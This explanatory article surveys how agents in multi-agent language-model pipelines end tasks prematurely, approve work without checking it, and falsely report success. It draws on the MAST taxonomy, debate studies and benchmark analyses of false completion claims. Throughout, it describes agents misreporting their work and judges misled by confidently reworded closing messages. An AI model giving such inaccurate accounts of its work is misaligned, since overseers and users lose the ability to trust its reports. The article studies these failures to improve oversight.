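# Premature termination and unchecked verification in multi-agent language-model pipelines

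## How a completion report travels through a multi-agent pipeline

A multi-agent pipeline is a set of language-model agents that divide a task among themselves and pass results to one another. Companies build such pipelines for software work, web research and customer support, where a job can be too long or too varied for one model. Because the agents communicate mostly in text, an agent can report that its part of the work is finished when it is not, and a second agent assigned to check the first can approve the work without examining it properly. In either case, the agent that coordinates the pipeline may start the next step even though the previous one has not succeeded.

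### Agents, orchestrators and verifiers

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called a harness, lets it use tools. The model writes a request, e.g. to open a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, define an agent more formally as having an initial state (its prompt), a running state (the record of the conversation so far) and actions (whatever it can do to its environment through tools).

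Programmers often set a maximum number of rounds for the loop, but it ordinarily ends when the model writes a closing message instead of another tool request, so the model that did the work also judges whether it is finished. Willison's *Building effective agents*, a software developer's notes on an earlier Anthropic guide, quotes the guide's advice that an agent needs "ground truth" from the environment at each step, such as the result of a tool call, to assess its progress. The basic loop does not force the closing message to agree with that ground truth.

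A pipeline puts several of these loops into a hierarchy. The orchestrator receives the whole task, assigns subtasks to subagents, collects their reports and decides what happens next. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent plans a strategy, starts several subagents that search in parallel and, once it has their findings, decides whether to start more. Each subagent has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at once) and returns only its findings. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* gives the example of a support agent that needs a customer's order history. The history takes up more than 2,000 tokens (word fragments), and a subagent condenses it to the 50 to 100 that the main agent needs. This compression is a large part of why people build pipelines, but it also means that the orchestrator learns of the tool results behind a subagent's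 summary, including error messages, only if the subagent mentions them.

Designs differ in how much the orchestrator can find out for itself. According to *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), the main agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, edits files and runs commands alongside its subagents. The orchestrator in *AOrchestra* (2026) never acts on the environment. It has two tools, Delegate and Finish, and for each subtask it chooses the subagent's instructions, context, tools and model. The subagents in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) see only their own instructions and the outputs they need from earlier subtasks, not the overall task. A subagent that receives a wrong result therefore has little to compare it with.

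Many pipelines also have a verifier agent that checks another agent's work. In the simplest arrangement, it accepts the work or returns it with feedback, and the cycle repeats until it accepts or the cycle reaches a limit. The check depends heavily on what the verifier receives. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), it gets the proposed answer, the original task and the supporting reports, and the orchestrator's instructions call for it to re-confirm the answer with independent searches. In Anthropic's sample code for a programming pipeline, it gets the requirements, a list of changed files, and tools for reading files and running tests. The surrounding program extracts a pass or a fail from the verifier's reply, so the verdict, like the work it concerns, reaches the next step as a message. Anthropic adds that more capable orchestrators can increasingly judge subagents' work without a separate verifier,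 and recommends keeping one mainly for weaker orchestrators, for checks that need special tools and for teams that want a fixed checkpoint.

### The report and the state of the environment

A completion report is the message or status value an agent sends to signal that its task is done. The environment state is the actual condition of the files, databases or services the agent worked on. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, illustrates the difference with a travel agent program. The program may end with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also cites WebArena, a set of test tasks for agents that use a web browser, which checks data behind the web page to confirm that a shop has received an order. Salesforce, the business-software company, applies the same rule to refunds,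 using the billing system rather than the chat transcript to determine whether one went through.

A false success occurs when an agent reports that it completed a task but the environment state shows that it failed. This need not involve deception, since the agent may have overlooked an error message or changed the wrong copy of a file. The orchestrator receives the same "done" in each case.

The state is harder to check for some tasks than for others. Program code is relatively easy because one can run it, but no database row settles whether a research summary is complete, and Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about that. A state check can also reject a good result. On a flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and, by Anthropic's account, got the customer a better result, but the test as written counted the attempt as a failure.

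### An invented example

Suppose an online shop's checkout applies a 10% discount code twice, so a customer with a $100 basket pays $81 instead of $90. A developer asks a pipeline to fix the bug and release the corrected version.

The orchestrator splits the job into a repair and a release, and gives the repair to a coding subagent. The subagent opens the file pricing.py, finds the duplicated line and writes a corrected version in a scratch session, a temporary workspace that disappears when the subagent finishes. It tests the corrected version there on a $100 basket and gets $90. It then asks the harness to save the new version in the shop's repository, the shared store of its code. The save returns an error because another process has locked the file. The subagent's next output is its closing message: "Fixed the double discount in pricing.py. A $100 basket now comes to $90." The $90 came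 from a real test, but the repository still holds the old code.

The orchestrator sends this message and the original request to a verifier and asks whether the work resolves the bug. The verifier compares the two texts and answers "approved" because the message names the right file and the right total. Under the orchestrator's rule, a completion report plus an approval is enough to start the release. A release subagent builds the shop from the repository and puts it online. The old code runs without errors, so the subagent truthfully reports the release as done. The orchestrator tells the developer that the fix is live, but the next customer with a $100 basket still pays $81.

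A person or program could have checked the environment state at several points. The coding subagent could have read the file back from the repository after trying to save it, or the harness could have run a test when the subagent tried to finish. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a stop hook, a script that runs the project's tests when the agent is about to end its turn. If the tests fail, the hook blocks the ending and returns the reason to the agent as an instruction to keep working. The hook would catch this bug only if the tests included a discounted basket. The shop's existing tests presumably did not, or they would have exposed the double discount already.

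The verifier could have discovered that the report was false by opening pricing.py or running a test purchase in the repository. Repeating the test in the subagent's scratch session would have produced $90 again and seemed to confirm the report. Cemri and colleagues observed that many verifiers, despite instructions to be thorough, did little more than check whether code compiles or look for leftover to-do comments. Checking whether the code in the repository compiles would also have missed the error, because the shop's old code compiles.

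Before starting the release, the orchestrator could have listed the changes made in the repository since the task began, and the list would have been empty. An orchestrator like the one in *AOrchestra* would have had to delegate this check. Anthropic suggests that subagents store their output in an external system and pass back a reference, so that the orchestrator can open the output instead of relying on a paraphrase. But a reference to pricing.py would look the same whether or not the file had changed, so it only helps if someone opens the file. The last chance to catch the bug before it reached customers was a test purchase on the newly built shop. Each of these checks takes a command or two, and the pipeline as described requires none of them.

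Cemri and colleagues, whose taxonomy of multi-agent failures comes from the University of California, Berkeley, have names for the kinds of failure involved:

- Premature termination: an agent ends a task or exchange before meeting its objectives.
- Incomplete verification: an agent omits a check or covers only part of what the task required.
- Incorrect verification: an agent carries out a check and reaches the wrong verdict.

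The coding subagent's closing message was a premature termination. The verifier's approval was an incomplete verification, since the verifier compared two pieces of text and never opened the file. If it had rerun the scratch version and approved on that basis, the verification would have been incorrect. The taxonomy doesn't separate these last two categories sharply. Its "incorrect verification" covers any failure to "adequately validate or cross-check" important information, which also describes a verifier that never opens the file. The two are easier to tell apart if "incorrect verification" is reserved for checks that were carried out.

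### Sensor, controller, actuator

Automated machinery depended on reported success long before language models did. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the usual arrangement in its glossary entry *Control Loop*, which takes its wording from *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023). A sensor measures a quantity in the process and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a set point, the value the operators want, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor. The process changes, the sensor produces a new reading, and the cycle repeats.

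A thermostat heats a room while its sensor's reading *m* is below the set point *r*, and stops when the two are equal. If the sensor is accurate, the room's true temperature *y* settles at *r*. If the sensor reads too high by a fixed amount *b*, then *m* = *y* + *b* and the room settles at *y* = *r* − *b*. With a set point of 20 degrees and a sensor that reads 5 degrees high, the room stays at 15 while the display shows 20. A better controller would only hold the room at 15 more precisely, because the fault is in the sensor. A stuck sensor is worse, because if the reading freezes at 18, the gap to the set point never closes and the heating never stops.

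A feedback controller can correct for an open window because its sensor registers the fall in temperature. It can't correct for a sensor error in the same way, because the reading is its only information about the room. Sensor failures of this kind contributed to the crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 and the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, and a false signal is the most likely explanation for the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

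In the shop example, the orchestrator corresponds to the controller, the completion report to the sensor reading, and the start of the release to the actuator command. A verifier acts as a second sensor only if it checks the environment itself. The verifier in the example relied on the coding subagent's message, so the orchestrator received two agreeing signals from the same source.

### When the check itself breaks down

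A verifier can also time out, crash, or send a reply from which the surrounding program cannot extract a verdict. The designer has to decide in advance whether the pipeline then lets the work pass (fail-open) or blocks it (fail-closed). If the shop's verifier timed out, a fail-closed pipeline would hold the release until somebody intervened, even if the repair was sound. A fail-open pipeline would release the shop, and the developer might receive the same message as after a genuine approval.

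A similar choice arises when the check works but the agent cannot satisfy it. Anthropic's sample code stops with an error after three rejected attempts and passes nothing on. The stop hook in Claude Code is more lenient. If the agent is already continuing because of an earlier block, the script lets it exit, since an agent that cannot fix the tests would otherwise loop forever. In *HTN-Orchestrate*, the orchestrator may finish without a verifier's confirmation when it has no distinct way left to get new evidence. For loops that stall, Anthropic recommends limiting the number of attempts, then either handing the matter to a person or returning the best attempt with caveats. Without the caveats, the recipient cannot tell that attempt from a result that passed.

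Both defaults apply only when a verdict is missing. In the shop example, the approval arrived on time and in the right format, so a fail-closed pipeline would have started the release just as a fail-open one would. Likewise, a thermostat's designer can make it switch off the heating when the sensor stops sending readings, but that doesn't help when the sensor reads 5 degrees high and keeps sending plausible numbers.

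## The Berkeley taxonomy of multi-agent failures

The names for the failures in the shop example come from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri and colleagues built it because a benchmark success rate shows how often a pipeline fails but not why. They circulated a first version in March 2025, revised it in April and October, and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Over those months their evidence grew from about 200 traces to 1,642. A trace is the full record of one run, with every message, tool request and result.

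### From reading traces to labelling them by machine

Human annotators began by closely reading more than 150 traces from five open-source frameworks: HyperAgent, which repairs software; ChatDev and MetaGPT, which simulate software companies; AG2, which the team ran on mathematics problems; and a system of agents for AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday services such as e-mail and music streaming. The team chose tasks that each framework was designed for and avoided artificially hard ones. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines of text, and each annotator spent more than 20 hours on them.

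The annotators used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive categories from the data instead of testing an existing hypothesis. They gave each failure a short label, compared it with the labels already in use, and continued until they found nothing new in further traces. They then condensed the labels into 14 failure modes in three categories: system design issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification.

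A taxonomy is of little use if two people apply it differently to the same trace, so three annotators labelled five traces independently. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *a* is the proportion of labels on which two annotators agree and *c* is the proportion expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most modes are absent from most traces. If a mode occurs in one trace in ten, two annotators who guess at that rate can expect to agree on 82% of traces, and a kappa of 0.88 requires agreement on about 98%.

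The initial kappa was only 0.24. The annotators rewrote definitions, split some modes and merged others until they agreed on all five traces, then tested the new version on traces they had not used to revise it. They report a final kappa of 0.88, which is high, but it comes from only 15 traces. A mode that occurs in one trace in ten would appear in about one or two of those 15, so the overall kappa is weak evidence of agreement on any single mode.

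Because reading all 1,642 traces by hand would have taken too long, the team gave the taxonomy to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and had it mark each of the 14 modes as present or absent in each trace. This LLM judge's labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.77. The team also held back two frameworks, Magentic-One and OpenManus, while developing the taxonomy, and agreement on those was 0.79.

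People read roughly a tenth of the traces, and the published frequencies are o1's judgements. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, a public copy of the labels for 1,242 of the traces, o1 is the only annotator. This is a little awkward for the verification modes, because to mark a trace with "incorrect verification", o1 has to decide whether another model's check was good enough, the same sort of decision the verifier in the trace got wrong. The kappa of 0.77 covers all 14 modes together, so o1 could be noticeably worse on the verification modes.

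### What the percentages measure

Four of the 14 modes concern when agents stop or approve work. The table gives their definitions, lightly reworded, and their frequencies in the October 2025 revision.

| Failure mode | Definition | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | Ending a dialogue, interaction or task before the agents have exchanged all necessary information or met the objectives, with a possibly incomplete or incorrect outcome | 6.2% |
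| No or incomplete verification | Omitting, wholly or in part, proper checking or confirmation of task outcomes or system outputs, so that errors may spread undetected | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | Failing to adequately validate or cross-check crucial information or decisions during the iterations, with possible errors or vulnerabilities in the system | 9.1% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | Failing to recognise the criteria that should end the agents' interaction, so that they may continue unnecessarily | 12.4% |

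Premature termination and the two verification modes make up the task verification category, which accounts for 23.5% of the failures that o1 recorded. System design issues, which include "unaware of termination conditions", account for 44.2%, and misalignment between agents for 32.3%. Because these are shares of failures, a share of 9.1% does not mean that 9.1% of runs contained an incorrect verification.

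Because o1 marks a mode at most once per trace, the proportion of traces with a given mode equals its share of all the modes marked multiplied by the average number of modes per trace. Incorrect verification would appear in about 18% of traces if that average were two, and in about 46% if it were five. A mode's share also depends on how common the other modes are. If a designer eliminated every case of agents running on too long, the share of incorrect verification would rise from 9.1% to 10.4%, even though the verifiers were no worse.

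The shares have also changed between revisions. The April 2025 revision, based on just over 200 traces, put task verification at 21.3%, though a second diagram in it, apparently left over from an earlier count, gives 31.4%. The October figures seem to be the latest, since *Maat* (Elina, 2026), a September 2026 paper on checking handoffs between agents, gives 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5% for the current revision. It is fair to say that task verification accounts for about a quarter of recorded failures, but a different mix of frameworks and tasks could easily shift that share by several points.

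In these data, agents fail to recognise the end of a task twice as often as they stop too soon. Failing to stop is also the easier problem for an orchestrator, because a loop that runs on wastes time and money but eventually hits the limit on rounds, where the harness can raise an error, whereas one that ends too early sends an ordinary completion report. However, the limit can also cut off a slow run that was on its way to a correct result, in which case the harness itself causes a premature termination.

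None of the 14 modes corresponds exactly to a false success. In one trace that Cemri and colleagues reproduce, an editor agent claims to have made an edit that it never made, much like the coding subagent in the shop. An annotator could call this premature termination, because the agent stopped before meeting its objective, or "reasoning-action mismatch", a misalignment mode for agents whose actions do not fit their stated reasoning. If nobody looked at the file, it is also missing verification. MAST classifies what went wrong in the process, and its frequencies can't be converted into a rate of false success.

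### A supervisor, a chess program and a missing reviewer

Premature termination was a particular problem in the AppWorld system. Its agents form a star, in which a supervisor receives the user's request and talks separately to specialised agents, one for each service. Cemri and colleagues suggest that this shape and the lack of a predefined workflow make it less obvious when the task is over.

Suppose a user asks for a playlist of all the songs a friend has recommended by e-mail. The supervisor asks the mail agent for the recommendations, and the mail agent stops searching after finding a message with three titles, missing an older message with two more. The music agent builds a playlist from the three titles and truthfully reports that it is ready. The supervisor now has a satisfactory answer from every service the request involves, so it finishes. In a pipeline with fixed stages, a designer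 could have added a stage that compares the result with the request, but in the star, the supervisor has to come up with that step itself. The April 2025 revision reports a 13.3% success rate for the AppWorld system, the lowest of six frameworks, though most of them ran on different benchmarks and the rates are not directly comparable.

The study's clearest verification failure concerns ChatDev, whose agents handle a program's design, coding and quality assurance. When the task was a chess game, the program passed superficial checks such as compilation but had runtime bugs, because no agent had validated it against the rules of chess.

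Compilation shows only that a program's text is well formed, so a chess program in which bishops move like rooks would still compile. Because the rules of chess are public and exact, a verifier could easily have gathered better evidence by replaying the opening moves of a published game and then attempting an illegal move to see whether the program refused it. Cemri and colleagues recommend adding checks of this kind, aimed at the user's actual objective, to the low-level ones.

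The chess case could count as either incomplete or incorrect verification. The reviewers correctly found that the code compiled but did not check the rules of chess, which suggests incomplete verification. They also approved a broken game, which looks like a wrong verdict. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their modes are hard to tell apart, so the combined share of the two verification modes, 17.3%, is more reliable than the difference between their individual shares, 8.2% and 9.1%.

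Other researchers have had the same difficulty applying MAST to their own traces. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which agents had to estimate the probability of a market outcome. In one, the later stages of a sequential pipeline gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had supplied any substantive evidence, which fits the verification category well. In another, the agents aligned with one another and settled on a midpoint, which did not fit any single MAST mode cleanly.

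ChatDev's quality-assurance phase did not fix the chess program, but it may have helped elsewhere. MetaGPT, which passes work from one role to the next, had 1.56 times as many failures in the verification category as ChatDev. Yet in the April 2025 chart, MetaGPT solved 40.0% of the same benchmark's tasks and ChatDev solved 33.3%. A pipeline with weak checking can still solve more tasks if fewer errors reach the check, so a count of verification failures is a poor guide to how often a system succeeds.

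### Changing the pipeline and keeping the model

To find out how much design matters, Cemri and colleagues modified ChatDev twice without changing the underlying language model. They first rewrote the role descriptions so that only the senior agent could close a conversation, because in some runs the agent playing the chief product officer had ended a discussion with the chief executive before the two had dealt with all the requirements. They then changed the workflow, which had run each phase once, in order. The new version looped back until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied all the reviews, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds.

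| Tasks | Original ChatDev | New role descriptions | New workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 program-writing tasks | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| HumanEval | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

On the 32 program-writing tasks, the original produced 8 working programs (25.0%), the version with new role descriptions 11, and the version with the new workflow 13. The gains over the original were 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points. If the runs are treated as independent samples, a rough 95% interval for the larger gain goes from −7 to +38 points, so the improvement is plausible but far from certain. The baseline also varies. ChatDev scored 33.3% in the April 2025 chart, which is almost as far above 25.0% as the result with new role descriptions.

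On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, the prompts gained 0.7 points and the new workflow 1.9, equivalent to about one and three exercises. ChatDev already solved nine in ten of the exercises, which left little room for improvement. The new workflow removed about a fifth of ChatDev's failures on both sets of tasks, while the prompts removed an eighth on the program-writing tasks and about 7% on HumanEval.

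Even after the larger change, 19 of the 32 programs did not work. The new loop ends on an approval that still comes from a language model in the role of an executive. The loop gives a rejected program another chance, but it does not fix a broken program that the chief technology officer approves at the first attempt, like the chess game.

### Whether better models would be enough

Cemri and colleagues conjecture from these results that "improvements in the base model capabilities will be insufficient" to deal with all the failures in the taxonomy. They cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents to argue that a badly structured organisation can fail catastrophically even when its people are capable, and they attribute many of the failures in their traces to how the agents coordinate.

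The ChatDev experiment supports part of this, since it suggests that a better design helps a given model. But it held the model fixed, so it doesn't show that a better model in the old design would have helped less. The traces come from models of 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and versions of Claude 3, so they can't show how stronger models behave. The conjecture is also easy to satisfy, since a single failure mode that survives every improvement would make it true.

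*ITBench* (Jha and colleagues, 2025) introduced 102 test scenarios for agents that run and repair companies' computer systems. The best agents of the time resolved 11.4% of the scenarios in site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied the taxonomy to 310 traces from ITBench scenarios. The traces came from Google's Gemini-3-Flash, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

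Gemini-3-Flash, the stronger model, had a mean recall (the proportion of correct answers a system finds) of 75.5%, and its failed traces contained 2.6 failure modes on average. GPT-OSS-120B had a recall of 12.4% and 5.3 failure modes per failed trace, because an early reasoning error tended to cause others. Some problems nearly disappeared with the stronger model. For example, GPT-OSS-120B lost track of its conversation history in 24% of traces and Gemini-3-Flash in none. Kimi-K2 often quit just before solving the problem or looped indefinitely.

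Checking did not improve in the same way. Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure across all three models, and it was 52% more frequent in Gemini-3-Flash's failed traces than in its successful ones. Agents found the right signals but finished without comparing them with the actual state of the system. But the same article later lists incorrect verification among the recoverable flaws that appear even in successful traces, and premature termination among the fatal ones. Cemri and colleagues had already found verification failures in successful runs of their own frameworks, and an earlier post on the project by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) described such failures as near-universal. A flaw that occurs in nearly every trace cannot do much to distinguish failed runs from successful ones. The safest reading is that poor checking was common everywhere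 and, for Gemini-3-Flash at least, more common when the run failed.

Sebin and colleagues conclude that prompt changes will not help Gemini-3-Flash much and that a run should require outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before ending. They cite earlier gains of up to 15.6% from manual changes such as prompt engineering, compared with up to 53% from structural changes such as an agent that summarises progress or fixed program rules for when to stop. The comparison is shaky because, in the ChatDev experiment, the 15.6-point gain came with the new workflow, and the new prompts alone gained 9.4 points. The article also doesn't give a baseline for the 53%.

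Incorrect verification persisted in the ITBench study even though each trace came from a single agent working with tools, which had no other agents to coordinate with. Turing, a company that sells evaluations to AI developers, reports a similar pattern in 2026 coding agents, whose self-checks tended to repeat the misreading of the task that had produced the wrong solution. Cemri and colleagues may well be right that verification failures remain as models improve, but their explanation, that the cause lies in how agents coordinate, fits these failures less well.

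### Debates that settle too early

MAST covers agents that agree too readily only indirectly, through modes such as "ignored other agent's input". In October 2026, Pitre, Hou and colleagues published a taxonomy devoted to such failures in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They studied debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Of 7,300 runs on questions in medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. They based the taxonomy on the 3,211 of those that lasted more than one round. It has six broad categories, and a debate can receive several labels.

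The frequencies here are proportions of debates, unlike MAST's shares. Failures to recover from an error or accept a correction appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, and failures to reach a decision in 83.4%. Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 successful debates, without telling the annotating model how they had ended, and 91.2% of these contained at least one error. Reasoning mistakes were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Premature consensus, in which agents agree before examining the evidence, occurred in 20% of the successful debates and 71% of the failed ones.

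Premature consensus is the group version of premature termination, in which agents stop investigating even though the debate may continue for several rounds. After agreeing too early, agents ignored a tool's result in 11.6% of cases, 2.79 times the rate in comparable debates without early agreement, though Pitre and colleagues caution that this does not establish cause. Agents that began in the minority with a correct answer failed to change the group's mind more than twice as often as they succeeded. Agents also became more confident as the debate went on, even when they were wrong, so an orchestrator that takes agreement or confidence as a sign of verification will often be misled.

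Pitre and colleagues asked an LLM judge to predict, one round in advance, whether premature consensus would occur. It scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple statistical model scored 0.75 without reading the agents' messages, using only signals such as how many agents disagreed, how often they changed their answers and how confident they were.

The debates mostly involved small and medium-sized open models, from LLaMA-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B, and did not include agents that work mainly through files and tools, such as software-development agents. An agent in a debate gives an answer, and there is no repository or database to check it against. The study therefore does not cover completion reports that misrepresent the state of the environment.

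Pitre and colleagues tested evidence that bears on the organisational explanation by comparing setups that differed in one feature and answered the same questions. Giving the agents a document-retrieval tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Neither increasing the number of agents from three to seven nor putting them in a hierarchy made a significant difference to the overall failure rate. Explicit roles had no detectable effect, whereas new role descriptions had seemed to help ChatDev.

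## Agents that report success when the task has failed

Measuring how often agents falsely report success requires a record of the outcome that does not depend on the agent's own account. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared such records from two public benchmarks with what the agents claimed. The paper has a single author and appeared at a workshop, and some of its headline figures measure something narrower than they seem to.

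### Customer service with a database behind it

In tau2-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. The customer may want a refund, a different flight or help with a faulty device. After the conversation, a program compares the final state of the environment with the state the task called for, and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models from the benchmark's public leaderboard, including 8,146 successes and 1,730 failures.

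An agent that fails a task can still report the failure honestly, e.g. by telling the customer that it cannot approve a refund. Advani separated honest failures from false successes by applying text patterns to the agent's last message in each failed run. A run counted as a false success if the message matched only phrases of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set", and as an honest failure if it matched only admissions or handovers, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. All other failed runs counted as ambiguous. There were 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs.

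| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The percentages are shares of failed runs and rely on crude text patterns. "Has been" counts as a claim of completion whatever follows it, so a closing remark that a flight has been delayed would match. In a manual check of 200 failed runs, human labels agreed well with the patterns, confirming 92 of 100 supposed false successes and 91 of 100 supposed honest failures. But the check left out the ambiguous runs, some of which may also be false successes. The patterns also don't test whether the particular claim is false. An agent might truthfully report that it cancelled an order and forget that the customer also wanted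 an address changed. Either way, an orchestrator would treat the unfinished job as done.

False reports of success made up 13% of failures for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 30–35% for two Claude models, and 79% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Advani found that in these runs it tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking the environment. Reasoning therefore doesn't always prevent false reports, but one model on one benchmark can't show that it makes them more likely.

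An orchestrator has no information about which runs failed, so the useful figure is the share of the "done" messages it receives that are false. If all 8,146 successful runs also ended in a claim of success, 616 of the 8,762 claims, or about 7%, would be false. By domain, the share would be about 11% for the airline, 12% for the shop and 0.4% for telecom. If all 361 ambiguous runs were also false successes, the overall share would rise to about 11%.

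One can reasonably assume that agents that succeed will nearly always say so. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested three configurations of agents that control robots by writing code. The agents correctly claimed success after 120 of 126 successful attempts, but reported failure after only 40 of 99 failed ones. In the other 59, they either claimed success or made no explicit claim. The configuration that failed least often, in 20 of 75 attempts, also reported the largest share of its failures, 14 of 20. The other two failed about twice as often and reported roughly a third of their failures.

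### A customer who can check

The 3% in telecom is the most encouraging result in the study. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the environment. In telecom, the simulated customer can also change it and see whether the repair worked, so an agent that announces a repair too early may learn from the customer that the device is still broken. Telecom agents also failed in 11% of runs, compared with 22% for the others, as one would expect if customers caught some mistakes in time.

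Telecom's lower share of false successes has other possible explanations. Telecom is the only domain of its kind in the benchmark, and it produced just 15 false successes. Troubleshooting a device is also a different job from processing a refund. The text patterns suit shops and airlines better because they contain words like "refund", "reservation", "booking" and "order". A telecom agent that closed with "your connection should work again" would match neither set of patterns, and the run would count as ambiguous. This mismatch can't explain the whole gap, because the share would still be only 21% if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success. Advani presents the effect of an independent check as a hypothesis, and testing it would take several domains with and without a customer who makes such a check.

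### Success as a database entry

In AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated services that Cemri and colleagues also used, an agent finishes by writing a status of "success" or "fail" to a database, so researchers don't have to interpret its prose to know which it reported. The benchmark's tests check what actually changed. Advani used 8,190 published runs by four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder) in four agent designs.

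| Agent design | Status "success" | Status "fail" | No status |
|---|---|---|---|
| react | 1,503 | 0 | 837 |
| plan_exec | 1,099 | 0 | 1,241 |
| full_code_refl | 1,224 | 293 | 823 |
| ipfuncall | 790 | 161 | 219 |

The first two designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, so every failed run with a status would have counted as a false success, regardless of how the agent assessed its own work. Advani therefore counted only the other two designs, and left out runs that stopped without a status. Of the remaining 1,879 failed runs, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success" and 454 had the status "fail".

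The two designs logged "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those entries (71%) were false. That rate is ten times the estimate for tau2-bench, mainly because these agents succeeded so rarely. They had about one real success for every three failures, whereas the tau2-bench agents had nearly five successes for every failure. The reliability of a "success" report therefore depends on how hard the task is for the agent as well as how candidly the agent reports failure. The two excluded designs would be even less useful to an orchestrator because they report the same status whatever happens.

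False successes made up 88% of the counted failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents made an average of 23 calls to the services before falsely claiming success and 37 before admitting failure, which looks like premature termination. On the hardest tasks, they made 51 calls before a false claim and 34 before an admission, so giving up early cannot be the only cause. The false-success rate also varied by service, from 65% for Amazon, where tasks such as placing an order require a definite change, to 94.5% for Spotify, where much of the work is reading.

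### Why language models that read the runs missed them

One safeguard is to have another language model read the run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried this on tau2-bench with five judges from 2024 and 2025. Each judge classified the task as complete or incomplete and gave a confidence, *c*, between 0 and 1. Advani converted this into a suspicion score of *c* for an incomplete task and 1 − *c* for a complete one. A run judged complete with 90% confidence therefore gets a suspicion score of 0.1.

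The measure of quality was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If *F* is the score of a randomly chosen false success and *T* the score of a randomly chosen true success, then

AUROC = P(*F* > *T*) + ½ P(*F* = *T*).

A judge that always finds the false success more suspicious scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the judge ranks the pair incorrectly more often than correctly. The table gives results for four versions of what the judge could read.

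| Judge | Whole run | Without the closing message | Only requests and tool calls with their results | Whole run plus task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not tested |

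Giving the judges a checklist or asking them to review the run turn by turn did not help either, and the best score in any condition was 0.640. The test set contained about 200 true and false successes, which gives that score a margin of error of about ±0.08. Differences between neighbouring cells are therefore mostly noise, but the scores are clearly poor overall.

Advani's explanation is that judges rely on how confident the ending sounds. Their average suspicion was 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs whose closing message contained words of completion than for runs with words of failure. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, the AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, so judges found the honest agents far more suspicious. This is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because an agent that admits failure has already told the judge that the task failed.

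A better test is to change only the closing message. Removing it improved Sonnet's score by 0.064 and o3-mini's by 0.076, but DeepSeek-R1's got slightly worse. Separately, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of failed runs that had honestly reported failure, so that they confidently announced success. As judges, GPT-4o and Sonnet each changed their verdict in only 11 of 45 cases. Confident wording therefore does mislead judges, but they also performed badly without it.

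The rest of the difficulty may lie in the records. A database that accepts a refund to the wrong card returns a normal confirmation, so a judge can only object if it has worked out what should have happened. The task specification lists the expected actions, which should have helped a great deal. It helped a little, raising Sonnet's score on the whole run from 0.576 to 0.632. Advani concludes that it made no difference, because Sonnet scored 0.640 without the closing message, but the like-for-like comparison is with the 0.576.

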